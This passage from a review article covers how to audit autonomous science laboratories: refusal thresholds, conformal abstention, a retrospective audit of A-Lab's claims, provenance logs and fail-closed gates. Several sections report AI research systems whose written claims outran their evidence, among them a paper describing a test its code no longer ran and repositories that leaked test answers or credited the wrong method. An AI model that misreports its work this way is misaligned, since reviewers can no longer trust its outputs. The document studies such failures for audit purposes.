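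The result also depends on δ. The maximum-rate scenario had a ρ of 0.260, only 4% above the threshold. At δ = 0.30, the program misses this failure, and at δ = 0.35 it misses all three. These misses are counted without applying the minimum gap, since none of the three scenarios had a gap above 0.8.

Four scenarios are too few to estimate error rates. A program that detects only 37% of unknown mechanisms would still catch three out of three about once in 20 tests. One control is even weaker evidence about false alarms, because a program that wrongly refuses half of all correct models would pass it half the time. Shah and Kartik call the test deliberately small and don't claim calibrated detection in other fields. They also audited past claims from A-Lab and public drug data.

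For comparison, they measured the uncertainty of the best-fitting model's predictions, or predictive variance, which raised no alarm in any scenario. A plausible explanation is that predictions can have low uncertainty and still be wrong. For example, a straight line fitted to 1,000 points on a curve will have a slope with very little uncertainty, even though the line misses most of the points.

But the comparison judged the predictive-variance measure by the threshold for ρ, which measures something else. A fairer comparison would have set a separate threshold, based on the values the predictive-variance measure produces for correct models. The test therefore shows that this measure stayed below 0.25, but doesn't rule out that it could provide a useful warning.

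Checking residuals can't detect a wrong explanation that fits the data well. It probably would not have flagged Adam's claim about YIL033C, or a claim of an ordered crystal structure whose diffraction pattern looks like that of the disordered version.

### What should happen after a refusal

Shah and Kartik describe refusal as a signal to stop and escalate, but after a refusal the published algorithm says to "flag library inadequacy; continue". The loop keeps choosing experiments that distinguish between models it has just flagged as inadequate. Someone must receive the flag and have the authority to pause the loop.

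That person should first find out whether the error is in the data or the library. Repeating the measurement on a new sample and on a known standard can reveal a contaminated vial or a faulty detector. If the mismatch remains, an expert can propose another explanation. The laboratory should then test that explanation on new data, because the expert chose it to fit the old data.

When a laboratory withdraws a claim, it also has to update the records of experiments that relied on it. Suppose a laboratory identifies a powder as X, uses it as an ingredient in 12 experiments and then withdraws the identification. The 12 measurements are still valid, but the records can no longer list X as the ingredient. The log should keep the original claim, the date and reason for its withdrawal, and a list of the results that depend on it. A-Lab's public correction came more than two years after its claims,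 so others had plenty of time to build on them.

A laboratory should make it harder to restore a claim than to keep it. In CARTOGRAPH's published loop, a refusal lasts only until ρ falls to δ or below. If ρ goes from 0.24 to 0.26 and back to 0.24, an identification with a large enough gap can disappear and return without anyone having found out why ρ rose. The laboratory could instead require ρ to fall below 0.20, or a person to approve, before it restores the claim.

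### Conformal prediction and other ways to abstain

Conformal prediction also sets a threshold from past cases, but with a mathematical guarantee. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) explains that the common "split" version scores each case in a set with known answers. A higher score means the answer agrees less with the model.

Suppose a laboratory has 99 single-phase samples of known identity and a program that gives each possible phase a probability. Each sample's score is 1 minus the probability the program gave to the correct phase. For 90% coverage, the laboratory takes the 90th smallest score, say 0.7. For a new sample, it lists every phase with a probability of at least 0.3. If the new sample comes from the same population as the 99, the list will contain the correct phase at least 90% of the time on average.

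A list with one phase allows a provisional identification. A list with several means the sample is ambiguous, and an empty list means the program should refuse to identify a phase. But this works only if the true phase is in the library, as with CrystalShift's probabilities.

Abstention methods also differ in which error rate they limit. Some limit the share of all cases in which the system answers and is wrong. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* argues that the share of given answers that are wrong is more useful. If a system gives answers for ten of 100 samples and five are wrong, the error rate is 5% by the first measure and 50% by the second. Someone who wants to use a compound the system has identified needs the second figure.

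Limiting errors among the answers requires a minimum number of refusals. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the formula. If a system is wrong in a share μ of all cases and the laboratory wants at most a share α of its answers to be wrong, it has to refuse at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

If 24% of a system's answers are wrong (μ) and the target error rate among the answers it gives is 10% (α), it must refuse at least 15.6% of the time. This minimum assumes that the system refuses only wrong answers. Of 100 answers, 24 are wrong, and refusing 15.6 of those leaves 8.4 wrong answers among 84.4, or about 10%. A real system will also refuse some correct answers, so it has to refuse more.

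Proving that a system meets the target takes many known samples. Suppose that 5% of the answers in a calibration set are wrong and the laboratory wants 90% confidence that the true rate is below 10%. With the simplest bound in Kotte's paper, it needs about 600 answered samples:

0.05 + √[ln(20) / (2 × 600)] = 0.10

Tighter bounds need fewer, but A-Lab's 58 targets would still be far too few.

The guarantee can fail when the samples change. Kotte calibrated language models on one data set and applied them to another in 16 cases where the models' error rate was above the target. The systems exceeded the target in 14 of these cases, even when an adaptive method adjusted the threshold. A stricter monitor, which received the correct answer after every output, certified none of the 16.

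*HalluPrism* (2026) argues that a score threshold alone can't guarantee an error rate on unrestricted new inputs. Any guarantee needs an assumption about how the new cases resemble the old ones. An autonomous laboratory searching for new compounds deliberately changes its samples, and that assumption is hard to check for a new compound.

The calibration answers can also be wrong. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) studies systems that turn questions into database queries, and reports that their measured risk depends on how people decide which calibration answers are correct. If a diffraction laboratory takes its answers from another program's analysis of the same patterns, its guarantee will cover agreement with that program, even when both make the same mistake.

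A laboratory could combine the two approaches by setting CARTOGRAPH's δ with conformal prediction. With at least 19 independent cases in which the library contains the right model, it could choose a threshold that causes a needless refusal in at most 5% of similar cases on average. This limit would apply only to a single check, and it wouldn't guarantee that the program detects an unknown mechanism.

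### The cost of refusing too often

A system that answers no questions makes no false claims but is useless. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which tests how language models check scientific claims, therefore measures the error rate together with the share of questions answered. A stricter threshold lowers the error rate only if wrong answers tend to score worse than correct ones. If 24 of 100 answers are wrong and the score is unrelated to correctness, withholding half of the answers will leave about 12 wrong ones among the remaining 50, so the error rate will still be about 24%.

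A laboratory can set separate limits for false claims and for missed compounds. *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (2026) treats undecided cases as the price of meeting both limits. Suppose that a test score averages 0 when a compound is absent and 2 when it is present, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases:

| Limit on each type of error | Reject the compound below | Claim the compound above | Undecided samples |
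|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.36 | 1.64 | 31% |
| 1% | −0.33 | 2.33 | 62% |

Reducing both error rates from 5% to 1% doubles the number of undecided samples. If 31% were undecided, about 760 of the 2,453 patterns that Dara processed at Berkeley would have gone to an expert. Reviewing them at half an hour each would have taken about 380 hours.

The right threshold depends on the costs. If a false claim costs *F* and a needless refusal costs *R*, refusing is cheaper when the chance that the claim is wrong exceeds

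*R* / (*R* + *F*)

If a false claim costs $9,000 and a needless refusal costs $1,000, the laboratory should refuse to make any claim with more than a 10% chance of error. In a quick screening test, where a false claim costs only another $1,000 experiment, it can accept claims with up to a 50% chance of error.

Refusals can also hide discoveries, because the library is unlikely to explain a new compound or mechanism. A loop should therefore record "no explanation fits" separately from "the reaction failed", and keep the data, as the Liverpool system did for the unidentified mixture Screening 9. Otherwise it may never return to the most interesting samples.

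## Auditing a set of past claims

A laboratory can test a rule for refusing claims by applying it to claims it has already made. In the usual design, called a retrospective cohort, an auditor applies one rule to a defined set of past claims and compares the results with labels obtained after the claims were made. This needs no new experiments, but the auditor can often see the labels before choosing the rule. Much of the procedure exists to limit that advantage.

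### Setting up the audit

The auditor first writes down which claims enter the cohort, for example every compound that a laboratory reported making between two dates, and what counts as a success. The definition of success can change the count a great deal. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 compounds that databases of calculated structures list as stable or nearly stable. They count a success only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before. Three compounds clearly met this standard, and the total rises to six if known compounds also count. In ten more cases, the product was a related disordered structure, in which elements shared sites. A-Lab's rule accepts disordered versions, so it could give as many as 16 successes out of 34.

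The labels should come from people who don't run the system and don't know the rule's result, and preferably from a different measurement. They need an "inconclusive" category, since even an expert could explain every peak in only 16 of the 20 reaction products that Fei and colleagues examined. Labels can also change after a more thorough search, which is how Di Gianluca and colleagues found earlier reports of three of their compounds and of the composition of a fourth. One of the compounds, YSnCu, was in the ICSD, although the Materials Project marked it as theoretical. The auditor should therefore record the source and date of every label.

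An auditor can add powder mixtures of known composition to the cohort, like the 40 that Wang and colleagues prepared on the A-Lab platform, so that some samples have labels before they are measured.

Next, the auditor chooses the rule and its threshold, preferably using a separate set of claims, and then applies them once. Trying several rules and reporting the best one can make a useless rule look good. Suppose four of 40 claims are unsupported and a rule flags eight claims at random. The rule has a 17% chance of catching at least two of the four. If the auditor tries ten such rules, the chance that at least one does this well is 85%.

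The report should then give every cell of the table comparing verdicts with labels, including those for claims the auditor couldn't assess. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a survey, recommends that future laboratories count attempted syntheses, reported candidates and confirmed phases separately. After the correction, A-Lab's figures are 57, 40 and 36. Finally, the auditor states what can't be learned from the cohort, such as how the rule would perform on another instrument.

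### CARTOGRAPH and A-Lab's 40 claims

Shah and Kartik applied a version of CARTOGRAPH's refusal check to the 40 compounds that A-Lab's published data list as full or partial successes. They took their labels from the January 2026 correction, in which Szymanski and colleagues upheld 36 of the claims and called four inconclusive. Shah and Kartik still counted a claim as confirmed if the only doubt was whether the compound's elements were ordered.

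They calculated a score for each claim:

ρ = √[ (R_wp/20)² + ((100 − w_target)/100)² + (w_alt/100)² ]

R_wp is the percentage mismatch between the measured pattern and the best manual fit. w_target and w_alt are the percentages of the sample, by weight, made up of the target and the largest other phase, respectively. A perfect fit to a pure sample of the target scores zero. An R_wp of 20% adds as much to the score as the complete absence of the target.

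This ρ differs from the one in the drug-concentration test, which compared the data with every model in a library. The A-Lab score summarises an existing refinement and doesn't test alternative structures.

Two invented samples show how the score works:

| | Sample A | Sample B |
|---|---|---|
| R_wp | 10% | 10% |
| Target | 60% | 40% |
| Largest other phase | 30% | 50% |
| Calculation | √(0.25 + 0.16 + 0.09) | √(0.25 + 0.36 + 0.25) |
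| ρ | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Verdict at δ = 0.776 | Pass | Flag |

Shah and Kartik set the threshold δ at the 95th percentile of the scores of confirmed full successes, which was 0.776. They then kept it fixed and applied it to all 40 claims:

| Label | Claims | Passed | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 36 | 32 | 4 |
| Inconclusive | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The rule flagged all four inconclusive compounds: CaGd₂Zr(GaO₃)₄, KBaGdWO₆, Mn₇(P₂O₇)₄ and Mg₃MnNi₃O₈. The four confirmed claims that it flagged came from complex mixtures.

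This pattern is unlikely to be luck. Eight claims picked at random from the 40 would include all four inconclusive ones only about once in 1,300 attempts. An expert who reviewed only the flagged claims would have found all four after checking a fifth of the cohort.

### What the flags were worth

Half of the flags were on confirmed claims. If passing a confirmed claim and flagging an inconclusive one both count as correct, the rule was right on 36 of the 40 claims. Accepting every claim without checking would also have been right on 36.

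The two policies lead to different mistakes, so their value depends on how serious those mistakes are. The rule sends eight claims to an expert and stops four that the data don't support. This is worthwhile if publishing an unsupported claim is more than twice as bad as using an expert's time to review a claim, which is almost certainly true when the claim is of a new compound in a journal.

Four detections out of four are weak evidence of a high detection rate. A rule that detects a share *p* of inconclusive claims will catch four in a row with probability *p*⁴. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval is the value at which this probability falls to 2.5%:

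*p*⁴ = 0.025, so *p* = 0.40

A rule that catches only 40% of inconclusive claims would miss six out of ten on average. The rule flagged 11% of confirmed claims in this cohort, but that share is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 3% to 26%. Even these ranges are probably too narrow for predicting results at other laboratories, because all 40 claims came from one diffractometer and one 17-day campaign. Some targets also share a type of structure (the supplement by Szymanski and colleagues sorts the 57 targets into 40 types), so one difficulty can affect several claims.

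#### The threshold

Shah and Kartik set the threshold δ using confirmed claims and then audited the same claims. By the 2023 classification, at most 33 of the 40 claims could have been in the calibration set. One or two of about 30 scores will be above the 95th percentile, so one or two of the four flags on confirmed claims resulted from how the threshold was chosen. The other flags were probably on partial successes, which contained less of the target and weren't in the calibration set.

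A-Lab could not have used this threshold in 2023, because calculating δ requires knowing which of its claims were right. A laboratory could avoid this problem by calibrating the rule on powders of known composition, or by setting δ after one campaign and testing it on the next.

The threshold δ is very uncertain. Shah and Kartik estimated its range by bootstrapping. They drew 2,000 new calibration sets at random from the original, with repeats allowed, and recalculated δ for each, which gave an interval from 0.496 to 1.088. At the lower end, the rule would flag both invented samples and even a pure sample with an R_wp of 10%, which has a ρ of 0.50. At the upper end, both invented samples would pass. Repeating the table of verdicts at each end would show how much the main result depends on δ.

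The score depends on choices that the calibration doesn't test. Dividing R_wp by 20 sets how much a poor fit counts compared with an impure sample, and Shah and Kartik don't explain why they chose 20. An auditor who already has the labels could, even unintentionally, pick a divisor that fits them. Publishing the formula before looking at the labels would remove this doubt.

#### Information from after the event

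R_wp came from the manual refinements that the A-Lab team made after the campaign. Szymanski and colleagues state that this re-analysis served only to check the results and did not influence A-Lab's decisions. The audit therefore tests whether the rule agrees with experts when it uses the experts' own fits. It doesn't show whether A-Lab could have caught the four claims with the automatic fits available during the run.

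It also means that the scores and the labels aren't independent, because both come from the same refinements.

An auditor could try the harder test because the A-Lab team has shared diffraction data for its reported successes, refined both with and without manual intervention. The auditor would calculate ρ from the automatic refinements, set δ using other samples, and compare the resulting verdicts with the labels.

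#### Simpler rules

A complicated score should do better than its parts. Shah and Kartik tested two simpler rules, setting each threshold in the same way:

| Rule | Inconclusive claims flagged | Confirmed claims flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ρ, with all three terms | 4 of 4 | 4 of 36 |
| Missing target only | 4 of 4 | 4 of 36 |
| R_wp only | 0 of 4 | 2 of 36 |

The share of missing target alone gave the same counts. The paper's main text compares ρ only with R_wp, which makes the combined score look more useful than it does beside the missing-target rule in the appendix. Shah and Kartik argue that the combined score is still useful because it records the quality of the fit for later readers, but a laboratory could record R_wp without including it in the score.

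Checking R_wp was unlikely to catch these four claims, because known phases resemble the targets so closely that a fit can be good whichever phase is present. A small target fraction is a more natural warning sign, because a minor phase has fewer clear peaks of its own.

The rule is therefore mostly a test of purity. In a two-phase sample, the missing target share equals the share of the other phase, so the same quantity enters ρ twice. If R_wp is 10%, the rule flags every such sample with less than 58% target. But if the software fits the wrong structure to an entire pattern, with an R_wp of 6% and a reported target share of 100%, ρ is 0.30 and the claim passes.

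The result would be very different with the critics' labels. Leeman and colleagues found at least one error in 35 of the 36 claims they examined, and 33 of those 36 are in this cohort, so at least 32 of the cohort's 40 claims would count as faulty. The rule flagged only eight claims, so it would have missed at least 24 faulty ones. Many of the objections concern order or novelty, which ρ doesn't measure, so this comparison mainly shows how much an audit depends on who supplies the labels.

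#### A flag is not a refutation

A flagged compound may still be real. The corrected supplement by Szymanski and colleagues cites a 1995 study of a material with the same composition as Mg₃MnNi₃O₈, and a 1988 study of one very close to CaGd₂Zr(GaO₃)₄. So both materials can probably exist in some form, even if A-Lab did not make them. The other two flagged compounds, KBaGdWO₆ and Mn₇(P₂O₇)₄, are among A-Lab's four best candidates for previously unreported compounds. A laboratory that deleted flagged claims could lose the results that most deserve another measurement.

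Shah and Kartik claim only that their result shows how to turn the published output of an autonomous laboratory into a log of passes and flags under a fixed rule. They don't claim that CARTOGRAPH settles which compounds A-Lab made. The evidence supports this narrow reading, and the published log is valuable because outsiders can use it to find the weaknesses described here. The abstract could easily give a more favourable impression because it reports the counts of 4 out of 4 and 32 out of 36 without the comparison with the missing-target rule.

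### Claims that drop out

The same paper contains an audit that excluded most of its data before the test. Shah and Kartik took measurements of chemicals in the body over time from a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) database. They kept one series per chemical, using only series in which the chemical had been swallowed and measured at least ten times within 24 hours, which left 96 series. They then excluded every series that at least one of CARTOGRAPH's three drug models failed to fit, which removed 88 of them.

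On one of the remaining eight series, a basic version of CARTOGRAPH did better than the rule that chooses the experiment on which the models disagree most. It tied with that rule on the other seven. In three of the eight, the starting data had already resolved the question, so every rule had to tie. The program's reported hit rate was 50% for all eight series and 80% for the five still open. If the 88 excluded series counted as misses, the rate would be about 4%.

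Counting all 88 excluded series as misses would be too harsh, because a fit can fail when the data are noisy or the fitting program can't find a solution. But they include the series most relevant to refusal. Shah and Kartik acknowledge that the failures suggest the three models are inadequate for many EPA chemicals, which is what their refusal check is meant to detect. Running the check on the excluded series, and recording why each fit failed, would have tested it on real data and far more thoroughly than the four simulated scenarios did.

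An audit outside chemistry handled exclusions better. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) followed a plan registered in advance to examine published claims about language models that developers had made smaller. The auditors could not assess five of the 16 eligible claims, and they list one main reason for each. Four lacked something the calculation needed, such as a sample size, and one concerned a quantity that the planned method couldn't handle.

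Excluded claims can be worse than average. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) compared a system called XCIENTIST with other AI systems that write up research. After a first check with limited effort, 198 claims remained unverifiable. A language model with web access then searched for more evidence:

| Source of the claim | Unverifiable at first | Supported later | Had drifted from the evidence | Still unverifiable |
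|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 26 | 22 | 1 | 3 |
| Other systems | 172 | 113 | 34 | 25 |

Dropping the unverifiable claims would have hidden one known error by XCIENTIST and 34 by the other systems, making the systems look more alike than they were. The reviewer was a language model, so the exact numbers are less certain.

When nobody can assess some of the claims, an auditor can still calculate the lowest and highest possible success rates. Suppose nine of 11 assessed claims hold up and five more can't be assessed. The success rate among the assessed claims is 82%. Among all 16 claims, it is 56% (9 of 16) if the other five are wrong and 88% (14 of 16) if they are right.

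### Discoveries that the laboratory missed

A cohort of positive claims has a built-in exclusion, because it leaves out everything the laboratory didn't claim. For each target, there are four possibilities:

| | Target is in the powder | Target isn't in the powder |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory claims it | Correct claim | False claim |
| Laboratory doesn't claim it | Missed discovery | Correct rejection |

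The A-Lab cohort covers only the top row. It can help estimate what share of the claims were right, but not how often A-Lab recognised a compound that was in the powder. The corrected paper lists 17 targets as not obtained. A-Lab missed nothing if none of those powders contained its target, but if all of them did, it recognised only 36 of 53 (68%), leaving aside the four inconclusive cases. Szymanski and colleagues report that they refined all the diffraction patterns by hand, which makes many misses unlikely. But they describe sharing only the refined patterns of the successes, so outsiders would need more data to check the failures.

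A laboratory can also miss a compound it wasn't looking for. While A-Lab was trying to make CaFe₂P₂O₉, one mixture heated to 800 °C produced new peaks that matched no known phase in the Materials Project or the ICSD, according to the supplement by Szymanski and colleagues. The software moved to higher temperatures, which eventually produced the target. The peaks may have come from an undescribed compound, but A-Lab made no claim about it, so an audit of A-Lab's claims would not examine it.

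*Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) describes a search for lithium halides that conduct lithium ions. Language-model agents used Dara's analysis of each sample, in which Dara chose the combination of phases with the lowest R_wp. After the campaign, the researchers inspected every diffraction pattern by hand and found that Dara had identified the main phases correctly throughout. It had sometimes fitted several versions of the same type of structure to a single peak, usually because the crystals in the sample were oriented the same way. It had also missed some minor impurities with weak or overlapping peaks.

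Unlike the A-Lab cohort, this cohort can reveal errors in both directions. Its labels are not fully independent, because the team checked its own campaign using the same scans. The paper describes the errors as "a few specific discrepancies", so readers who want an error rate have to count them in the supplementary data. A useful table would separate missed impurities from missed targets, which matter more.

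A-Lab has since produced a larger data set that could support such a count. *The Precursor Genome* (2026) covers 1,351 scans of 1,035 samples. Researchers reviewed the automatic refinements and redid the analysis by hand when they disagreed with the software. Counting how often they added a phase and how often they removed one would give separate estimates of missed phases and false ones. The researchers knew what the software had proposed when they judged the scans, though, so they may have accepted some plausible mistakes.

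If checking every rejected sample would take too long, an auditor can inspect a random selection. If *n* rejected samples contain no missed target, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate of misses is below

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This limit is roughly 3/*n*. It is 18% with 15 samples and just under 5% with 60. About 247 of A-Lab's 353 recipes didn't produce their target, so checking 60 of those would cover about a quarter of them.

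A small audit can be misleading, as a study of software that writes medical notes shows. In *One note in three* (2026), a panel of language models judged whether the notes omitted important facts. One of those models then audited the panel's refusals to report an omission, including refusals it had voted for. In a pilot of 15 refusals, it found none that the panel had made because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. In a sample of 40, it found ten (25%). *One note in three* attributes the difference to the size of the pilot. But if the true share were 25%, a random sample of 15 would contain no such cases only about once in 75 attempts, so the samples may also have been chosen or read differently.

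An auditor of an autonomous laboratory could take two samples of its rejections. A random sample would give the rate of missed targets. A sample of patterns with unexplained peaks would be more likely to turn up a new compound, but it would overestimate how often the laboratory misses one.

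## Turning a log into an independently confirmed result

An auditor can examine only what a laboratory has recorded and shared, which in A-Lab's case leaves out most of the data on its failures. Fuller logs would solve that problem, but they wouldn't independently confirm a result, because the entries come from the same system that made the claim.

### What a log can prove

A complete log can show which commands the software sent, which settings and thresholds it used, which files the instruments returned and what the software concluded from them. A laboratory can make later changes easy to detect by storing a hash of each file, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if they are altered. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the previous one, so anyone who rewrites an old entry must also rewrite all the later ones. *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability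 for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) recommends such measures where the stakes are high.

The hash of a mislabelled file is as valid as the hash of a correctly labelled one. A log can't prove that the vial contained the powder on its label, that the thermometer was accurate or that the software interpreted the data correctly.

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about provenance records, which track the data, code and agents behind an output. These records show what a system ran, but not why a research claim is correct. Running the same steps again doesn't settle whether the claim is correct, because a language model may make different choices the second time.

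Their examples include an experiment by The AI Scientist, a system that writes machine-learning papers. The plan was to test a model by splitting the data in several ways. A later revision of the code effectively tested only one of them, but the finished paper still described the broader test. The plan, the code and the paper contained all the facts needed to find the error, but somebody had to compare them.

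### One claim from raw file to published sentence

Suppose that the laboratory trying to make oxide X heats five batches of A and B, and that its software reports 92%, 88%, 84%, 61% and 55% X. The published paper states: "Heating A and B at 900 °C gives X with a purity of 88%." The claim can go wrong at any of six links:

| Link | What the log contains | How the link can break |
|---|---|---|
| Label to powder | The vial's barcode | Somebody filled the vial from the wrong bottle |
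| Setting to temperature | A thermometer reading of 900 °C | The thermometer reads 20 °C high, so the furnace was at 880 °C |
| Powder to raw file | A diffraction file with a time stamp | The instrument's clock is slow, so the software matches the file to the previous vial |
| Raw file to phase amounts | The program version, model library and fit | The library lacks a similar known oxide, or half of the powder is glass |
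| Five results to one number | All five percentages and a pass mark of 80% | The average leaves out the two batches that failed |
| Number to sentence | The draft and its revisions | "88% of the crystalline part, in three batches" becomes "a purity of 88%" |

A reader can find the last two errors from the full log alone, which shows that the five results average 76% and that the phase analysis covered only crystalline material. The log helps much less with the first two. Detecting the wrong temperature requires a second thermometer or a substance with a known melting point, and detecting the wrong powder requires a new measurement of the bottle's contents.

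### The record an outsider needs

An outsider who wants to check such a sentence needs seven things:

- *Raw data.* These are the instrument's original files, before any program subtracts a background or fits a model.
- *Calibration.* The laboratory should include its readings on known standards and the error of each device's clock. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*, propose logging clock offsets and drift explicitly, because the order in which messages arrive can't establish which device acted first.
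- *Software versions and prompts.* This covers the language model, the phase library, the optimiser and the device drivers. As Kumar and colleagues point out, a good result belongs to the whole system unless separate tests trace it to one component.
- *Failed runs.* A useful log distinguishes a bad proposal from a good one that a safety rule blocked, and both from a device that broke down. Zhang and colleagues designed their event records to separate these cases.
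- *Human interventions.* If a chemist moved a vial, restarted a furnace or corrected a prompt, the log should record when and why.
- *The selection rule.* This is how the laboratory chose the results it reports, how many attempts it chose from, and whether it fixed the rule beforehand.
- *A link from each claim to its evidence.* A link to a folder is too vague. The reader needs the file, the value and the comparison that led to the claim.

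Rasheed and colleagues propose measuring such links in four ways: how many claims have a link, whether the linked evidence supports the claim, whether the record shows conflicting evidence, and how much work a check takes. The first two measures can differ a lot. If 36 of a report's 40 claims have links but only 27 of those links lead to supporting evidence, then 90% of the claims look documented but only 68% have documented support.

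Incomplete records also limit how later readers can use a correct result. Kumar and colleagues left numerical claims out of their review when they couldn't establish the task, the experimental setting or the number of attempts behind a percentage.

### MADS-CPS and actions that nobody can undo

The best time to find a missing record is while the sample still exists. *MADS-CPS*, a 2026 proposal for autonomous laboratories, sets out a contract that software can check for every run. The laboratory declares an "assurance envelope", the bounds within which it vouches for the run. A checker then looks for the required records and tests whether a replay matches the original. The contract also allows auditors restricted access to the records.

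Its last part is a fail-closed gate, which blocks irreversible actions unless the checks succeed, so a missing record blocks an action just as a bad one does.

In a hypothetical case, a laboratory plans to dissolve its entire 50 mg sample of X to measure the composition. Before the robot adds the acid, the checker looks for the diffraction file, the calibration file and the phase analysis, then reruns the analysis to see whether the phases match. The calibration file is missing, so the robot doesn't add the acid, and the powder can be scanned again. Without this check, the laboratory might have discovered the problem only after dissolving the powder.

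*MADS-CPS* tests the contract in a robot laboratory setting. In a set of eight challenge cases, the checker returned the expected verdict on every deliberately introduced fault. Replays matched the originals in all the reported settings. Swapping the controller, the program that coordinates the equipment, made no difference under normal conditions, but the controllers behaved differently when coordination became harder.

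Eight cases are few and may not resemble the faults that real laboratories produce. For example, a calibration file from the wrong instrument will pass a rule that only requires a file to exist. Replay is also limited because it repeats the software's steps on stored data without heating the powder again.

A strict gate also costs time. If a laboratory requires six records and each is missing in 2% of runs, the gate will block

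1 − 0.98⁶ = 11%

of runs. This is a reasonable price before using up the only sample, but a poor reason to stop a robot from weighing more powder.

*Structure Before Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar gate for finished files in scientific workflows. After a file passes every mandatory check, a language model reviews the results, the open issues and the file's history, and answers "approve", "reject" or "uncertain". Anything except "approve" blocks the release. The model can therefore add an objection but can't override a failed check.

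### Claim-aware observability

MADS-CPS checks whether a run has the required records. Yin and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory ask whether a reader can trace a sentence in a report to its evidence. An ordinary log lists events, such as a call to a language model or a program that ran for seven seconds. A reviewer may have to read hundreds of entries to find the measurement behind a claim.

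Their proposal gives each object that matters its own identity in the log. They call such an object an "individual", whether it is a powder, a file, a draft or a claim. For oxide X, the main records would be:

| Record | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | One version of one object | The powder, its diffraction file, the claim "this powder is X" |
| Operator | An event that produces one object from others | The phase analysis |
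| Fitness record | A verdict on one object, with the evaluator's version | "Supported", from version 2 of a phase checker |
| Lineage | The chain of objects and operators | Powder, scan, analysis, claim |
| Archive | A selected set and every change to it | The list of accepted compounds |
| Steering command | A human instruction and its effect | A chemist's order for a second scan |

Two further kinds of record identify the run and the person, agent or instrument that made each entry.

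The most useful part is the treatment of claims. Each claim has an evidence binding, which names the file, the value read from it, and the rule that connects the value to the claim. In one example from Yin and colleagues, a draft gives a score of 87.4, but the table behind it contains 84.7. A checker compares the two and attaches a failed verdict to the claim. A reviewer can then list all claims with failed or missing evidence and start there.

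The log records derivation and support separately, because a sentence in a final report may derive from a series of earlier drafts without the data supporting any version of it. The log is also append-only, so if a new measurement contradicts a claim, the new verdict is added without replacing the old one.

Yin and colleagues cite the A-Lab dispute as one reason for their proposal. They describe how a novelty claim could link to the diffraction file, the set of known compounds and the rule for calling something new. A later reader could then find the source of a disagreement. For Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, the problem lay in the check against the training data. For MgTi₂NiO₆, the two sides disagreed about the rule for counting a disordered product as the target. Such a log would have shown this sooner, but it wouldn't have shown which rule was right.

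Some laboratories will want to keep data private. Under this proposal, they can block access to a file but not delete its log entry, because otherwise reviewers couldn't tell private evidence from missing evidence.

The proposal has no experimental results yet. Yin and colleagues suggest comparing how quickly reviewers find unsupported claims with and without these records, using the best existing logs as the baseline. They consider it an open question how finely to divide the work into objects. Recording every scratch file would again give the reviewer too much to read, while recording only the final table would hide how the laboratory selected its rows.

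Software can also create the links during the research, which is easier than reconstructing them later, when nobody may remember which of four similar files an agent used. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) describes a Google prototype that does this, along with an automated audit for AI-written papers.

### How often usable records exist

Ding and colleagues surveyed 24 systems, mostly for computational research, and found that 83% had released code and 38% had released seeds or traces. Of the five systems closer to laboratory work, three had released code and only one, ChemCrow, had released seeds or traces. Ding and colleagues did not test whether any of the released code still runs.

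One person classified the systems from the full papers, and a second reclassified ten of them from the abstracts alone. The two agreed on 90% of the entries for released material, but on only 60% each for whether a system checks novelty and whether it discloses how it selected results, and 50% for its level of autonomy. Abstracts often omit such details, which probably explains part of the disagreement. Even so, the figures for code and traces deserve more trust than the survey's finding that 38% of the systems report any novelty check.

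Released code doesn't guarantee that anyone can check the results. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 188 repositories produced by AutoSOTA, an automated research system, and could not verify 92 of them. In 79 cases the data or a trained model was unavailable, in ten the code was missing, and in three there was no report to compare with the code.

They then compared the other 96 reports with the code and tried to reproduce the reported numbers:

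| | No inconsistency in the code | At least one inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers reproduced | 25 | 8 |
| Numbers not reproduced | 43 | 20 |

Of the 188 repositories, 25 (13%) passed both tests. The other 87% don't necessarily contain false claims. In one case, a file that should have held a trained model contained a web page. Shen and colleagues could run only the last stage and got an image-quality score of 30.66, compared with the reported 32.24. They classified the result as blocked rather than wrong.

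The eight repositories in the upper right of the table had reproducible numbers, but their code didn't do what the report described or had some other fault, such as exposing the test answers during training. In a separate example, a report credited an improvement to one statistical technique while the code used another. A reader who reran such code and got the same number might wrongly take this as confirmation of the method.

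Automatic auditing helped, though not enough to replace people. The team's program, ReAgent, reached the right verdict on both tests for 71% of the 96 repositories. Going by its published scores, it caught 23 of the 28 repositories with inconsistent code and wrongly flagged 16 of the other 68. An older auditing method caught all 28, but it flagged 94 of the 96 repositories, so it would have saved a reviewer almost no work. All the repositories came from one system, and the rates could be quite different for others.

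### Testing an auditor with deliberate errors

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for computational research that saves a checkpoint at every step, including the code and the reasoning up to that point. Audit agents, which are language-model agents that search another system's records for mistakes, can trace a claim through these checkpoints and rerun the analysis behind it.

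The team deliberately inserted errors into the records and had an audit agent look for them, which it did with an F1 score of 96.5%. In a separate test, some participants could use an audit agent, while others had only the paper and the code. The proportion of reported findings that matched an inserted error was nine times as high among those with the agent. Queen and colleagues also report that scientists with audit agents found 14 times as many valid errors as scientists who reviewed the work manually.

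The differences are large, but the first group had both richer records and an agent to search them, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Inserted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones, which can appear consistently in the plan, the code and the text.

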